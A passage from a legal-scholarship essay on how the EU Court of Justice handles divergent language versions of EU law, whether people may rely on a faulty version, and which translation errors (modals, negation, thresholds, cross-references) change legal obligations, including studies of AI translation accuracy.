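Officially, the Court does not let a majority of speakers or of language versions decide. In *EMU Tabac*, the buyer's side wanted the Court to disregard the Danish and Greek versions because the two countries had only 5% of the Community's population. The Court answered that a version's weight cannot depend on the size of the population that uses it. A 2019 case against Amazon concerned whether online shops must always give customers a telephone number. Most versions, including the English with "where available", suggested that only shops with a telephone line had to do so. The Spanish *cuando proceda* and the German *gegebenenfalls*, both roughly "where appropriate", left this open. The Court held that comparing the versions did not resolve the issue.

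Even so, the Court often follows the majority of the language versions. *Zurita García* (2009) concerned foreigners who did not meet the conditions of the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control. The Spanish version required the authorities to expel them, but all the other versions made expulsion optional. The Court held that it was optional. According to Szabados, this was mainly a literal reading, though the Court added that the wording of the other versions clearly reflected the legislature's intention.

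In *Origin of Fish* (1985), the Court adopted a reading that only the German version clearly supported. Under the customs rules, fish came from the country whose ship had "taken" them "from the sea" (*extraits de la mer* in French). When ships from two countries work together, one may net the fish and the other lift them aboard. The Commission said the words meant catching the fish in the net, while the British government said they meant raising the net out of the water. Both claimed to rely on the literal meaning of the English and French words. The Court agreed with the Commission because its reading suited the purpose of the customs rules and the other versions did not exclude it.

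The cases suggest that the Court decides by the law's purpose and uses the number of language versions that agree as support. Advocate General Sharpston said much the same, that the Court prefers the majority's meaning when it matches the aims of the law. Jacobs, writing in 2004, saw a more specific use for a majority, which can justify concluding that a minority version contains a drafting error or that an ambiguity in it should be resolved a particular way. In a case on the Latvian version of one rule, for example, the Court dismissed an omission as "clearly an editing mistake".

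If one version differs from all the others, that is reasonable evidence that it contains a slip, because translators working separately seldom make the same mistake. The evidence is much weaker if the source text was ambiguous or wrong. It would also be weaker if one AI system had produced most of the versions, since they would not be independent readings. Software that flags the odd version out would have correctly flagged the Spanish text in *Zurita García*, but in the fish case it would have flagged the German text, the only one that clearly stated the meaning the Court adopted.

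### How many versions does the Court really compare?

The Court examines far fewer language versions than its formula implies. Paluszek searched the Court's website for judgments up to June 2013 that mentioned language versions, added some well-known older ones and removed those on other subjects, which left 80 judgments. Paluszek generously counted a version as examined if the judges, an Advocate General or a party had referred to it.

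Even so, all the versions counted as examined in only 19 of the 80 judgments. In 11 of those, the Court or the Advocate General merely said so, with a phrase such as "all versions". Only four contained the Court's own analysis of the provision in every language, and all four dated from when there were 11 official languages. In 55 judgments the number of versions examined was below half. Some languages came up much more often than others:

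| Language | Official since | Share of relevant judgments that examined it |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1958 | 94% |
| German | 1958 | 93% |
| English | 1973 | 89% |
| Spanish | 1986 | 75% |
| Italian | 1958 | 71% |
| Dutch | 1958 | 65% |
| Danish | 1973 | 44% |
| Greek | 1981 | 38% |
| Polish | 2004 | 24% |
| Irish | 2007 | 14% |

For newer languages, the figures cover only judgments given after the language became official. Paluszek concludes that comparing all the versions is an ideal rather than the Court's actual practice.

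The legal scholar C. J. W. Baaij looked at a much longer period, from 1960 to 2010. Bajčić reports that, by Baaij's count, the Court compared versions in 4.2% of its preliminary rulings and compared all of them in just 1.4% of judgments. These figures are much lower than Paluszek's because they include the many cases in which language was never an issue.

Bajčić then examined 14 judgments from 2018 in which a divergence between language versions played a part, and found a real comparison of the versions in five. The number may be four, since one of the five also appears among Bajčić's examples of judgments without a real comparison. None of the 14 judgments compared all the versions. In most of them, the Court of Justice or the lower General Court relied on the purpose and general scheme of the legislation without first comparing versions. When the Court did compare versions, it did not explain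 how it had chosen the languages.

All these studies measure what the judgments record, which may be less than what the judges did. The judges may have compared versions and not mentioned it because they found no difference, or an Advocate General may already have made the comparison. In *Teglgaard* (2018), Danish farmers had broken the conditions for their subsidies. The French text cut the payments for the year inspectors found the breach, while the other ten original versions pointed to the year it took place. Advocate General Sharpston's opinion examined the wording in detail, but the judgment relied mainly on purpose and on principles such as equal treatment and proportionality.

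Judges' legal assistants also increasingly come from several countries. Ćapeta expects them to look up a difficult term in their own languages, so someone is more likely to notice a difference. But after several short stays at the Court, Ćapeta did not think that comparing versions was routine there. The Court may compare versions more often than the record shows, but probably still less often than its formula requires.

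### Does the method treat readers fairly?

Ćapeta defends the method. Another language version can clear up obscure wording, and it can also show that a seemingly clear sentence has a second possible meaning. The Court does not rank languages by size or age. It would look for a law's purpose even if Europe had only one language, so multilingualism changes its decisions less than people think. In Ćapeta's view, having many languages may even be a blessing, because it stops lawyers from pretending that words have one fixed meaning.

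Ćapeta also responds to the concern about legal certainty, arguing that in any dispute about the meaning of a law, one side loses despite having followed the law as it understood it, even in countries with a single language. That is true, but a careful reader can notice an ordinary ambiguity, while nothing in the Romanian text on state aid would have alerted a reader that its meaning was in doubt. Ćapeta concedes that if a word is misleading in only some languages, people who read the law in those languages are worse off, which could amount to indirect discrimination by nationality.

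Critics worry most about the freedom judges gain when they interpret a text by its purpose. They can again cite Ćapeta, who accepts that the Court seldom consults the drafting documents and that the purpose it finds depends a good deal on its own view. Bajčić objects that the Court rarely explains how it derives the purpose from all the versions. It sometimes relies on the preamble, which itself exists in 24 languages, and sometimes on the Commission's arguments. Bajčić also finds the method circular, because if wording cannot settle the meaning, it is unclear how comparing more wording can.

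Keeping to the literal meaning would not solve this because, as Szabados points out, the Court gives some words their everyday sense, others a professional sense, and others a special EU sense, without saying how it chooses. It relied on the everyday sense of "tether" in the case of Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer who had tied up calves with rope. But in a British tax dispute over the word "charitable", it gave the word an independent EU meaning. It said that all the language versions mattered in determining that meaning, but did not examine them.

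Purpose restrains judges more when they can establish it precisely. In *Stauder*, they knew which words the committee had struck out of the draft, which left little room for invention. In the egg liqueur case, the Court relied on aims such as consumer protection and fair competition, which are so broad that they could often support more than one answer. The strongest criticism concerns cases of this second kind, where a purpose that readers could not have worked out in advance overrides a clear text in their own language.

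### Proposals for a reference language

Schilling proposes that every EU law have a single authentic version. Until then, Schilling would have courts weigh a person's trust in their own language version against the need to treat everyone alike. A single authentic text would settle which language counts, but people could still disagree about its meaning, as the parties in the fish case did when they drew opposite conclusions from the same English words. Most Europeans would also have to obey a text they could not read, because the version they could read would have no authority.

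Baaij proposes making English the EU's principal language, since it already has a special role in interpretation. This would bring the law closer to how the institutions work. The Romanian judge who first heard *On Air Media* reasoned similarly and relied on the English "original", but the companies objected that this had no legal basis, and Van der Jeught agrees. The "vanishing original" would also make a rule favouring the English version hard to apply.

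Another objection to letting the English version prevail automatically is that it may be the one that differs from the others. In a 2018 case about disciplining a member of the European Parliament, the Parliament relied on the English version of its rules, which mentioned "disruption of Parliament", and argued that this covered damage to its reputation. The French, German and Italian versions referred only to disrupting Parliament's business or activities. The General Court resolved the difference by looking at the rules' context and purpose. If the English version had prevailed, the Parliament would have had a much stronger case for the wider disciplinary power it claimed.

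A more modest reform would be to compare only the versions in a short official list of languages. This would at least make current practice open, since French, German and English already come up in about nine out of ten language cases. But a language not on the list may have the clearest wording, as Danish and Greek did in *EMU Tabac*. Paluszek points out more generally that a version nobody has examined might fit the purpose of the law better than any of those compared. An unexamined version also cannot influence the result, so its equal status means very little.

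Bajčić would keep all the languages and make them easier to compare. National judges would get a database of EU legislation where they could search for a term and see the language versions side by side. This would fit well with *Consorzio*, because a court can only take account of divergences that it knows about. The main weakness is that a search shows where the wording differs, but not whether the obligations differ too. A judge in Stuttgart could have found *individualisé* next to the German phrase in seconds, but would still have had to work out whether the coupon needed a name.

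## Can people rely on the version they read?

The Court of Justice's rulings explain what a provision has meant all along, so they can disadvantage people who followed a faulty language version. Two principles of EU law could protect them. Legal certainty requires rules that let people know precisely what their obligations are. The protection of legitimate expectations covers people who reasonably relied on what a public authority had led them to believe. So far, the extent of this protection has depended on whether the version in the reader's language was missing, wrong, or wrong and later corrected.

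### No official version

When ten countries joined the EU on 1 May 2004, the EU had not yet published all its existing law in their languages. That September, customs officers in the Czech city of Olomouc fined Skoma-Lux, a wine importer, for repeatedly misclassifying a red wine called Kagor. One of the rules it had broken was in a Commission regulation whose official Czech text came out on 27 August 2004, after the infringements.

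The customs authorities argued that Skoma-Lux had known the rules anyway, because it had traded internationally for years and could have read a translation at customs offices or online, where the Czech finance ministry had posted it. The Commission added that a Czech text had been on the EUR-Lex website since November 2003, and argued that the rules should apply to anyone who could be shown to know them.

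The Court disagreed in *Skoma-Lux* (2007). Authorities cannot enforce a regulation against individuals in a member state until the EU has published it in the Official Journal in that state's language, even if those individuals could have learned of it in other ways. The judges reasoned that only proper publication lets people know exactly what they must do, and that people in the older member states already had regulations published in their languages. They also held that individuals should not suffer for the EU administration's failure to publish in time. The regulation stayed valid and still bound member states.

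The protection seems to cover the version in the country's language rather than the one in the reader's mother tongue. Under the interpretation that Langheld (2016) finds more plausible in *Multilingual Norms in European Criminal Law*, a Czech company operating in Germany has to read the German text.

### A faulty version that comes to light in court

Readers have had much less protection when the published version contained a mistake. In 2005, Dutch prosecutors charged Dirk Endendijk, the farmer who had tied up calves with rope, under Dutch rules based on an EU directive. The directive's English text used "tether" and the French *attache*, but the Dutch used *kettingen*, "chains", so Endendijk argued that the rule did not cover rope. In April 2008 the Court answered that the Dutch text could not decide the matter alone and that other versions used a general term. It held that tying a calf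 by any means counts as tethering, an interpretation under which Endendijk had committed an offence.

The EU reissued the directive in a tidied-up form in December 2008, eight months after the judgment, but van der Jeught notes that it did not correct the Dutch wording until 2015.

The second Dutch case concerned rice paper from Vietnam. Heuschen & Schrouff, a food importer, made an error in its customs declaration because the Dutch text of the relevant provision, unlike several other language versions, did not expressly mention the goods. Three years later the authorities demanded payment. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the Dutch text differed from the English, French, German and Finnish ones. It cancelled the demand because a taxpayer could not be expected to check customs rules in foreign languages. Dutch customs had itself applied the faulty text for a long time without noticing.

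The Dutch Supreme Court then referred the question to the Court of Justice, which followed the other language versions in November 2008. The Commission had meanwhile decided that Heuschen & Schrouff had been negligent. The company challenged this decision in both EU courts and lost, so it had to pay. The judges held that an experienced importer must make enquiries and seek every possible clarification.

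Van der Jeught calls the payment a fine, but it was more likely import duty that customs had failed to collect. Van der Jeught also writes that the Amsterdam court annulled the tax authorities' "demands for payment", and that the Commission decided whether the authorities should recover the money. Unlike a fine, which punishes a company, a late demand for duty makes it pay what the correct rule required from the start. The demand can still hurt an importer who has already sold the goods at a price that did not include the duty.

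In 2012 a Latvian company, Kurcums Metal, tried to extend *Skoma-Lux* to faulty versions. It was disputing the customs classification of cables made of polypropylene and steel, and the Latvian text differed from all the others in the company's favour. The company argued that people entitled to a published version are also entitled to an accurate one. The Court rejected this and repeated that no single version can override the others. It decided the case without an Advocate General's opinion, which it usually does only when a case raises no new question of law. Langheld therefore doubts that the judges meant to settle how much protection individuals deserve, although the Court confirmed its position two years later.

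### A faulty version that the Commission corrected

The Romanian state aid case, *On Air Media* (2025), is the first in which the Court dealt directly with the effects of correcting a language version. Under EU rules, governments generally may not give certain kinds of aid to an "undertaking in difficulty". According to the English text in AIB's *Undertaking in Difficulty Definition in Commission Regulation (EU) 651/2014*, a limited company is in difficulty when accumulated losses have used up more than half of its share capital. The exception for small and medium-sized firms was meant for those less than three years old, but the Romanian version had "at least" in place of "less than", which gave the exception to long-established firms.

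In August 2020 the Commission approved a Romanian scheme to help firms through the pandemic. Firms already in difficulty at the end of 2019, as the regulation defined it, were not eligible. The scheme offered up to €2,000 per firm, according to LexisNexis' *EU competition update* (2025). On Air Media and Different Media received about €1,945 each. They were 13 and 18 years old, so the exception covered them under the Romanian text of the regulation. The Commission corrected that text in March 2021, more than six years after the regulation came into force, and in 2022 the Romanian authorities asked for the money back.

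The two firms lost in the first court and appealed. The appeal court in Bacău asked the Court of Justice whether the correction applied from the start and, if so, whether the authorities could still recover the aid. Advocate General Szpunar (2025), in *On Air Media Professionals*, described the issue as what happens to aid that a state granted under a text that was wrong but properly published.

The Court held that the correction applied retroactively from the day the original regulation took effect. This was far from obvious, because the correcting regulation was to enter into force twenty days after publication and did not mention the past. Romanian courts had disagreed on the point, and some scholars, including Baryń and Kowalski, thought that corrections of substance should apply only to the future. But the Court wanted the versions to be uniform for the earlier years too. In *Comparative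 Law and Language*, van der Jeught objects that the versions had differed for all that time, but sees no better solution.

Even so, the firms could keep the money. Legal certainty normally rules out retroactive EU acts. The Court allows exceptions if the public interest requires them and the act duly respects people's legitimate expectations. It found that the firms had such expectations on three grounds:

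- The Romanian authorities had set up the scheme and decided to grant the aid.
- The Romanian text in the Official Journal, to which the scheme referred, was clear, though wrong.
- The Commission had approved the scheme.

In paragraph 65 the Court added that, in the circumstances, nobody could blame the firms for not checking the other language versions. Nothing in the Romanian wording "gave rise to any difficulty of interpretation".

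### Do the cases fit together?

Van der Jeught thinks the rulings are inconsistent. An importer that may well have known the rules escaped a fine because the official text was missing, while a farmer who followed the official text was found guilty. The contrast is sharper in *On Air Media*, where the Court protected firms that had read only their own language version and did not mention *CILFIT* or *Consorzio*, the judgments behind the duty to compare versions.

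Van der Jeught argues that if the Commission had retroactively corrected the Dutch customs text after Heuschen & Schrouff had paid, *On Air Media* would have required the authorities to cancel the payment, where national procedure allowed it. The company's rights would then depend, strangely, on whether the Commission corrected its own mistake. But the correction is unlikely to be the reason for protecting readers, because it put the Romanian firms' money at risk. If those firms deserved protection because they had relied on a clear official text, other readers should have the same protection before anyone corrects the error.

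The best way to reconcile the cases is to look at what the authorities did. Two of the three grounds in *On Air Media* concern decisions by the Romanian authorities and the Commission, not the text. Endendijk had no official approval for tying calves with rope. The Commission's approval had helped the Romanian firms, but the Commission found Heuschen & Schrouff negligent, even though the company could point to how Dutch customs had long applied the text. If the authorities' actions are the deciding factor, paragraph 65 protects fewer people than it first appears to, because it would not necessarily help someone who relied on a clear but wrong text without any official decision.

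The wording may also have mattered. The Romanian condition was clear, but the Dutch sentence about calves began with the general verb *aangebonden*, "tied up", before mentioning chains, so a careful reader might have wondered whether it also covered rope. Van der Jeught argues that the obligations in both Dutch cases also seemed clear. This is convincing in the rice paper case, since the Amsterdam judges did not find the error obvious and customs officials had missed it too.

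Professional experience explains less of the difference in outcomes. The judges held it against Heuschen & Schrouff but gave it no weight in *Skoma-Lux*, although that importer was also experienced. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference either. Van der Jeught considers the Dutch company worse off because it had to pay a fine, while the Romanian firms risked losing only a subsidy they should never have received. If the Dutch payment was import duty, however, both cases were about taking back a benefit that the correct rule had never allowed, which makes the different outcomes harder to justify.

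### When should a reader become suspicious?

The duty to compare could be limited to readers who know, or should know, that something may be wrong with their own version. Van der Jeught calls this a criterion of doubt. The Court seems to rely on it in paragraph 65 but has never defined it. *Consorzio* is little help because it concerns the duties of supreme courts, not those of farmers or importers.

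Michal Bobek, who later became an Advocate General, considered a more precise test in a 2009 article on corrections, which van der Jeught quotes. Under this test, a correction could apply to the past if a normally diligent reader of EU legislation could have detected that something was wrong with the text. Otherwise, people could rely on the text as it stood until the correction. The institutions would bear the risk of hidden errors, and readers would only be expected to notice obvious ones.

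Bobek doubted that the test would work, since everyone could set the standard at a different level. A missing comma might alarm one reader and go unnoticed by another. Courts apply standards of reasonable care in many other fields, so this objection may not rule the test out. But it is more serious here because people need to know whether they can trust the text before they act, and a judge would decide only afterwards how careful they should have been.

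*On Air Media* shows that whether people can rely on the version they read depends heavily on what a careful reader is expected to consider. The Romanian wording was clear, but the rule was odd because it let a government support a company that had been in difficulty for years but not a new one. Van der Jeught suggests that even a less diligent company might have found this peculiar. The Court did not discuss the oddity and considered only whether the wording was hard to interpret. That makes the test easier for readers to meet, since they do not have to ask whether a clear rule makes sense as policy.

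### Protection for people who acted in good faith

Mańko (2016), in *Multilingualism, Divergent Authentic Versions of a Legal Rule and Legitimate Expectations*, proposes an "authentic version" defence, which would let people rely on the official text in their own country's language until the Court rules on its meaning. The argument takes equal authenticity literally. Suppose a rule *R* exists in nine languages, *a* to *i*, and the versions fall into three groups with different meanings, or norms (*N*). Between publication and the Court's ruling, the position is:

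(*R*ₐ, *R*_b, *R*_c) → *N*₁

(*R*_d, *R*_e, *R*_f) → *N*₂

(*R*_g, *R*_h, *R*_i) → *N*₃

After the Court rules, all nine versions lead to a single norm *N*_E, which may be one of the three earlier norms or a new one that the Court derives from the rule's purpose. Mańko argues that if all the versions have equal force and no fixed rule resolves conflicts between them, three norms coexist until the Court decides. EU lawyers cannot accept this, because the law is supposed to be uniform. The alternative is that nobody can know what the rule requires until the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with legal certainty. In either case, Mańko concludes, readers should be able to rely on their own version in the meantime.

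A Danish marina might have benefited from being able to rely on the Danish text of an EU directive. The directive exempted the letting of property from value added tax, but not the letting of sites for parking "vehicles". The Danish word, *kjøretøjer*, covers only wheeled transport on land. The Court ruled that boats were vehicles too, so the marina's moorings were taxable. It acknowledged the narrower Danish meaning but did not consider whether the marina could have relied on it.

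Mańko would limit the defence to individuals, smaller firms and non-profit bodies that act in good faith and cannot easily get legal advice in several languages. A large importer could therefore not use it, even if the version in its own language was completely misleading. The defence would apply mainly against public authorities, for instance in tax and customs cases. In disputes between private parties, only the weaker side, such as a consumer or an employee, could use it. Otherwise one company could make another bear the consequences of the EU's mistake.

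Koen Lenaerts, now President of the Court of Justice, and José Gutiérrez-Fons reject this kind of protection. In a 2013 article that Mańko discusses, they argue that it would treat people unequally, because the same rule would apply differently depending on the language of the national proceedings. This objection has merit, since German marina operators could fairly complain if they paid tax on moorings and Danish operators did not. But the Court also relied on equal treatment in *Skoma-Lux*, in the sense that people in every country should have the same chance to learn their obligations. Someone with a misleading text does not have that chance. Mańko considers such a reader worse off than one with no text at all, because the error creates the illusion of access to the law.

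Van der Jeught proposes a smaller change. The Court of Justice would keep giving each rule one meaning for the whole EU, and national judges would decide whether a person who had followed a faulty version in good faith should suffer for it. A court in Zutphen did something like this when Endendijk's case came back from Luxembourg. Prosecutors had first offered a settlement of €500 and now asked for a fine of €250 or five days in prison. In October 2008 the judge found Endendijk guilty but imposed no penalty, seeing no reasonable purpose in punishment. Endendijk was a conscientious farmer, and it had taken a Court of Justice ruling, which the case had helped bring about, to establish that the method was unlawful.

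This approach keeps the law uniform and lets judges take account of what people knew. But it also leaves readers dependent on a judge's discretion, after a lawsuit that may cost more than the sum at stake, and national judges may not always have that discretion. The Amsterdam court tried to protect Heuschen & Schrouff for much the same reasons, but the company still lost. Van der Jeught would therefore like the Court of Justice to state expressly that national courts may make such exceptions.

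### Criminal law

People have the strongest case for relying on the version they read when the state wants to punish them. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids convicting people of acts that were not offences when they committed them. The European Court of Human Rights still allows judges to clarify the law through interpretation, provided that people could reasonably have foreseen the result. It is hard for defendants to foresee a meaning that appears only in languages they cannot read.

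In *Röser* (1986), the Court of Justice gave little attention to whether people can rely on the version they read. Hans Röser, a German wine producer, had added concentrate from Italian grapes to 1,659 litres of Federweißer, a drink consumed while still fermenting. EU law allowed such enrichment only in the zone where the grapes had grown. Röser read the German text as covering only drinks that were to become table wine, and the trial court acquitted him. The Court of Justice accepted that the German text was unclear, but followed the clear English, French and Italian versions, which made the enrichment unlawful. Its Advocate General called this conclusion "very severe" but saw no alternative. The Court also held that a rule of EU law has the same meaning in criminal cases as in any other. Langheld finds it striking that the judges said nothing about the defendant's position.

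Comparing versions can also help the accused. In another German case, a man named Nguyen had bought ordinary medicines from which people can extract an ingredient of methamphetamine. EU rules on such ingredients exempted medicinal products and various other preparations "compounded in such a way that they cannot be easily used". The German court of first instance thought that condition applied to medicines too, which would make Nguyen guilty of illegal trading. In the French text, however, "compounded" was *composées*, a feminine form that could not refer to the masculine *médicaments*. The Court of Justice ruled in line with the French version in 2015, which led to an acquittal.

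Langheld proposes that criminal courts separate two questions. The judge would first establish what the rule means from all the language versions, as courts do now, and then ask whether an average citizen in the defendant's position could have foreseen that meaning from a version the defendant understood. If not, the rule would remain valid but the court would not apply it in that case. A German who cannot read Bulgarian could not escape punishment because of a mistake in the Bulgarian version. Under this test, Endendijk would have had a good argument for acquittal, not just for going unpunished.

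Deciding which language version the defendant may rely on is the difficult part. Using the language of the trial would be simplest for the court, but a Dane on trial in France would then depend on a text they might not understand. Langheld would let defendants invoke any version they can credibly claim to have understood. Knowing a second language in which the text was correct should not count against them, because that would penalise people for learning languages. The burden on courts would still be limited, since they would not have to check all 24 versions for mistakes. Langheld accepts that many such exceptions together could weaken the uniform application of EU law, and that judges might be tempted to look only at their own version.

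Van der Jeught also wants defendants to have the benefit of the doubt, unless they acted in bad faith or could easily have noticed an obvious mistake. A 1981 case about wheat exports shows why the bad-faith exception is needed. A company had based its customs declaration on the German wording, and the Court seems to have suspected it of deliberately exploiting a loophole. The Advocate General called profiting from such defects an abuse. Most of the examples here are less suspicious, but courts would need to distinguish honest reliance on the wording from deliberate exploitation.

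### When the mistake reads well

If a machine translation reversed a condition but read fluently, its readers would be in the same position as the Romanian firms, since even Bobek's careful reader would have no reason to check another version. The people harmed by the error may never find out, and anyone who benefits has little reason to report it, so it can last until someone compares the versions for another reason.

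By making language versions easier to compare, AI could also change what courts expect of readers. Van der Jeught suggests that it could help national judges detect divergences. Importers could use the same tools, and a customs authority might then argue that an experienced company should have checked its own version against others before relying on it. That argument would fit the duty to make enquiries in *Heuschen & Schrouff*, but it would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 65. It would also make readers responsible for checks that the EU should have made before publication.

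Publishing sooner also carries a risk. Under *Skoma-Lux*, authorities cannot enforce a regulation against people in a country until the EU publishes the official version in that country's language. After *Kurcums Metal*, a mistake in that version does not by itself excuse the reader. If the institutions used AI to publish a version earlier but checked it less carefully, the rule would become enforceable sooner, but its readers could be worse off than if the institutions had waited.

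## Which translation errors change an obligation?

Many translation errors leave everyone's duties unchanged. For example, the Irish version of the GDPR gave Strasbourg instead of Brussels as the place of signature. In October 2020 the Council of the EU circulated a draft correction of this slip, together with other errors in 14 language versions. One of the others, in the Czech version, had made compulsory fines optional. The Council handled both errors under its procedure for "obvious errors".

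### The parts of a rule

What matters is whether an error changes a part of the rule. A rule determines who has a duty, whether they must, may or must not act, what the act is, and under which conditions, with any exceptions, thresholds and time limits. Take an invented clause:

> The operator of a warehouse shall report a chemical leak of 10 litres or more to the authority within 24 hours, unless the leak stayed indoors.

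Changing one part at a time gives a different law each time, and every new sentence is still good English.

| Part | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person | "operator" becomes "owner" | A company that rents the warehouse no longer has to report |
| Duty or permission | "shall" becomes "may" | The operator can stay silent |
| Act | "report … to" becomes "record … for" | The operator writes the leak down but need not tell anyone |
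| Condition | "chemical" becomes "toxic" | Leaks of harmless chemicals no longer count |
| Threshold | "10 litres or more" becomes "more than 10 litres" | A leak of exactly 10 litres needs no report |
| Time limit | "24 hours" becomes "one working day" | A leak on Friday evening can wait until Monday |
| Exception | "unless" becomes "even if" | Indoor leaks need a report too |

### "Shall", "may" and "may not"

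Logicians write O(*A*) for "*A* is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". An act is forbidden if it is obligatory not to do it, O(¬*A*), and permitted if it is not forbidden, ¬O(¬*A*). Moving the "not" in translation can therefore change the obligation. If *A* is reporting a leak, O(¬*A*) forbids the operator to report it, while ¬O(*A*) only means that the operator doesn't have to. English "must not" has the first meaning, but German *muss nicht*, which looks equivalent, usually has the second. "May not" can mislead even within English, because in a law it forbids something, while in ordinary prose it often means that something might not happen.

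Languages also mark duties differently. In the English GDPR, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) "shall document" data breaches. The German version uses the plain present tense, *dokumentiert* ("documents"), so anyone translating from German has to recognise that this apparent statement of fact is a command.

The Czech articles on fines used the verb *lze uložit*, which allows authorities to impose a fine. The Council of the EU replaced it with *se uloží*, which requires them to. The practical difference may have been smaller than it looks, because both wordings refer back to a paragraph that requires authorities to weigh the circumstances of each case. The Spanish text in *Zurita García* had the opposite error, making an optional expulsion compulsory.

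Some evidence suggests that AI systems alter modal verbs more often than people do. Su, Kwok and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts*, compared human and GPT-4 translations of 50 Hong Kong judgments. GPT-4 kept the basic patterns but used a narrower range of modal expressions and shifted their type or strength more often than the human translators. Not every shift changes a legal result, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the finding suggests a weakness but does not give an error rate for current systems.

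Software that drafts or paraphrases may also soften duties. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted words such as "must", "should" and "have to" in advice from people and from eleven language models. People used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, and the models used them between 13 and 34 times. A model that drafts a regulation may well imitate legal style and use "shall" as often as a lawyer would. But a model asked to put a regulation into plain language could easily turn a duty into a recommendation.

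Models may also rely too much on words such as "must" to recognise a duty. In one test in *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), GPT-4o detected an obligation in 6% of sentences without an obligation word, and in 99% once they contained a negated one such as "must not". A prohibition is a kind of obligation, so the second figure is not an error in itself. The size of the increase is more worrying, because a model that depends on the keyword could overlook a duty expressed in the German present tense.

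### Negation

Under Article 43 of the GDPR, the bodies that certify data protection practices must tell regulators why they granted or withdrew a certificate. The Irish version had an extra "not" before "withdrawn", so a body had to explain why it had left a certificate in place, but not why it had taken one away. In 2018, the Council of the EU had corrected the reverse mistake in the Bulgarian version, where a "not" was missing from the heading of Article 14. The heading described the article as covering data from the person concerned, though it covers data from other sources. A heading rarely creates a duty by itself, and anyone who read the article would have seen the mistake.

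Older translation systems often dropped or reversed negations, but newer ones seldom do. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on short sentences. The models kept the negation in 96–100% of negative sentences translated from English, 99–100% from French, 97–99% from Vietnamese and 89–97% from Chinese. The Chinese figure is too low, because about nine in ten of the apparent failures that the researchers inspected were sound translations, such as "unclear" for "not clear", which their software did not count as negative.

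The researchers could also reverse a translation's meaning by adding or removing a single pattern in a model's internal activity. A pattern they extracted from English sentences worked for other languages too, which suggests that the models represent "not" in much the same way in all of them.

This is good news for simple prohibitions, but laws contain harder cases. Nguyen and colleagues used sentences with a plain "not" next to the main verb. For their second set, taken from more natural text, they also rejected sentences where uncertainty about what the "not" covered could lead to different translations. These choices made the experiment cleaner but left out sentences like "the operator shall not store fuel and solvents", which may ban storing either substance or only storing them together.

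Translating "not" is also easier than working out what it excludes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For instance, a model might answer "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. So a model could translate a prohibition correctly and then explain it wrongly.

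### Numbers and limits

Phrases such as "at least" and "less than" set both a boundary and a direction. Under Article 8 of the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16. The Irish version had "over 16" instead of "at least 16", and the next sentence required a parent's consent for children under 16. Read strictly, the text left a child who had just turned 16 in neither group. Such an error affects only people exactly at the boundary, while a reversed direction, like the Romanian "at least", misclassifies everyone.

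Software can also keep the number and change what it measures. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examined test questions that the translation system DeepL had translated into EU languages. In a Danish question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian question, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong. If a safety rule's minimum distance changed from 10 feet to 10 metres in the same way, the required distance would more than triple.

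### "And", "or" and qualifiers

A rule that applies if *A* and *B* are true covers fewer cases than one that applies if *A* or *B* is true. A corrigendum to the GDPR corrected "and" to "or" in the condition for appointing a data protection officer. According to Mondaq's *European Parliament publishes a corrigendum to the GDPR*, the correction matched the guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national privacy regulators.

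The same set of corrections by the Council of the EU also replaced an "or" with "and" in Article 65, which covers disputes between national regulators that their joint board has to settle. Under the original wording, the board had to step in when one regulator objected to another's draft decision *or* the other rejected the objection, so, taken literally, any objection was enough. The corrected text requires both an objection and a refusal to follow it. These two mistakes were also in the English text, so a reader could not have found them by comparing a translation with the English and had to ask whether the rule made sense.

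Qualifiers cause trouble when they could apply to one noun or to several. The GDPR generally bans the processing of genetic data, and of biometric data used to identify a person. In the Hungarian version, the phrase about identification stood before both kinds of data, so the ban covered genetic data only if the purpose was to identify someone. A laboratory testing for hereditary diseases could have argued that this ban did not apply to it, though the separate ban on processing health data might still have applied. Hungarian puts such phrases before the noun, so the translator has to decide which nouns they cover. French can show this through grammatical gender, as with *composées* in the German medicines case.

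### People, terms and cross-references

Laws often give similar names to bodies with very different roles. The Spanish version of the GDPR provided for fines if the "supervisory authority" (the regulator) failed in certain duties, so taken literally, it would have required the regulator to fine itself. The text should have named the "monitoring body", an organisation that checks whether companies follow a code of conduct.

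A Czech mistake of this kind was much harder to spot. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, may depart from the controller's instructions only if the law requires it. The Czech text referred to the law that applies to the controller instead of the law that applies to the processor. If the controller and processor are in different countries, different laws may apply to them.

The Greek version of the GDPR used three terms for consent. It defined consent as *συγκατάθεση* but elsewhere also used *συναίνεση* and *έγκριση*. *Έγκριση*, which normally means "approval", appeared in the list of breaches that carry the highest fines. A company that had ignored the rules on consent could have argued that the list did not cover those rules.

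Inconsistent terms are also among the most common complaints about machine translation of legal texts, according to Biel (2026), in *AI Literacy for Legal Translation*. Language models may use terms more consistently than dedicated translation systems. Biel cites one study that found this, but warns that language models can also vary a term.

A wrong cross-reference attaches the wrong conditions to a rule. The Irish-language version of the GDPR referred to an Article 54a that does not exist. For the right to complain, the Bulgarian version cited Article 73, on the chair of the regulators' board, instead of Article 77. Both numbers were probably left over from earlier drafts. An error in the Croatian version was harder to notice, because the text cited the first paragraph of Article 11 instead of the second, and both deal with data that do not identify anyone.

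### Omissions

A translation can omit a time limit and still read as a complete sentence. Under the GDPR, a controller must answer a person's request "without undue delay and in any event within one month". The Spanish version left out "without undue delay", so a company that could have answered in two days seemed free to take the whole month. The words "in any event" remained, which might have made a careful reader wonder what had come before them.

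Article 49 allows certain transfers of data to countries outside the EU only if several conditions are met. The Irish version listed the conditions but omitted the main clause containing the restriction. Anyone who tried to apply it would have noticed that the sentence was incomplete.

### When a translation is clearer than the law

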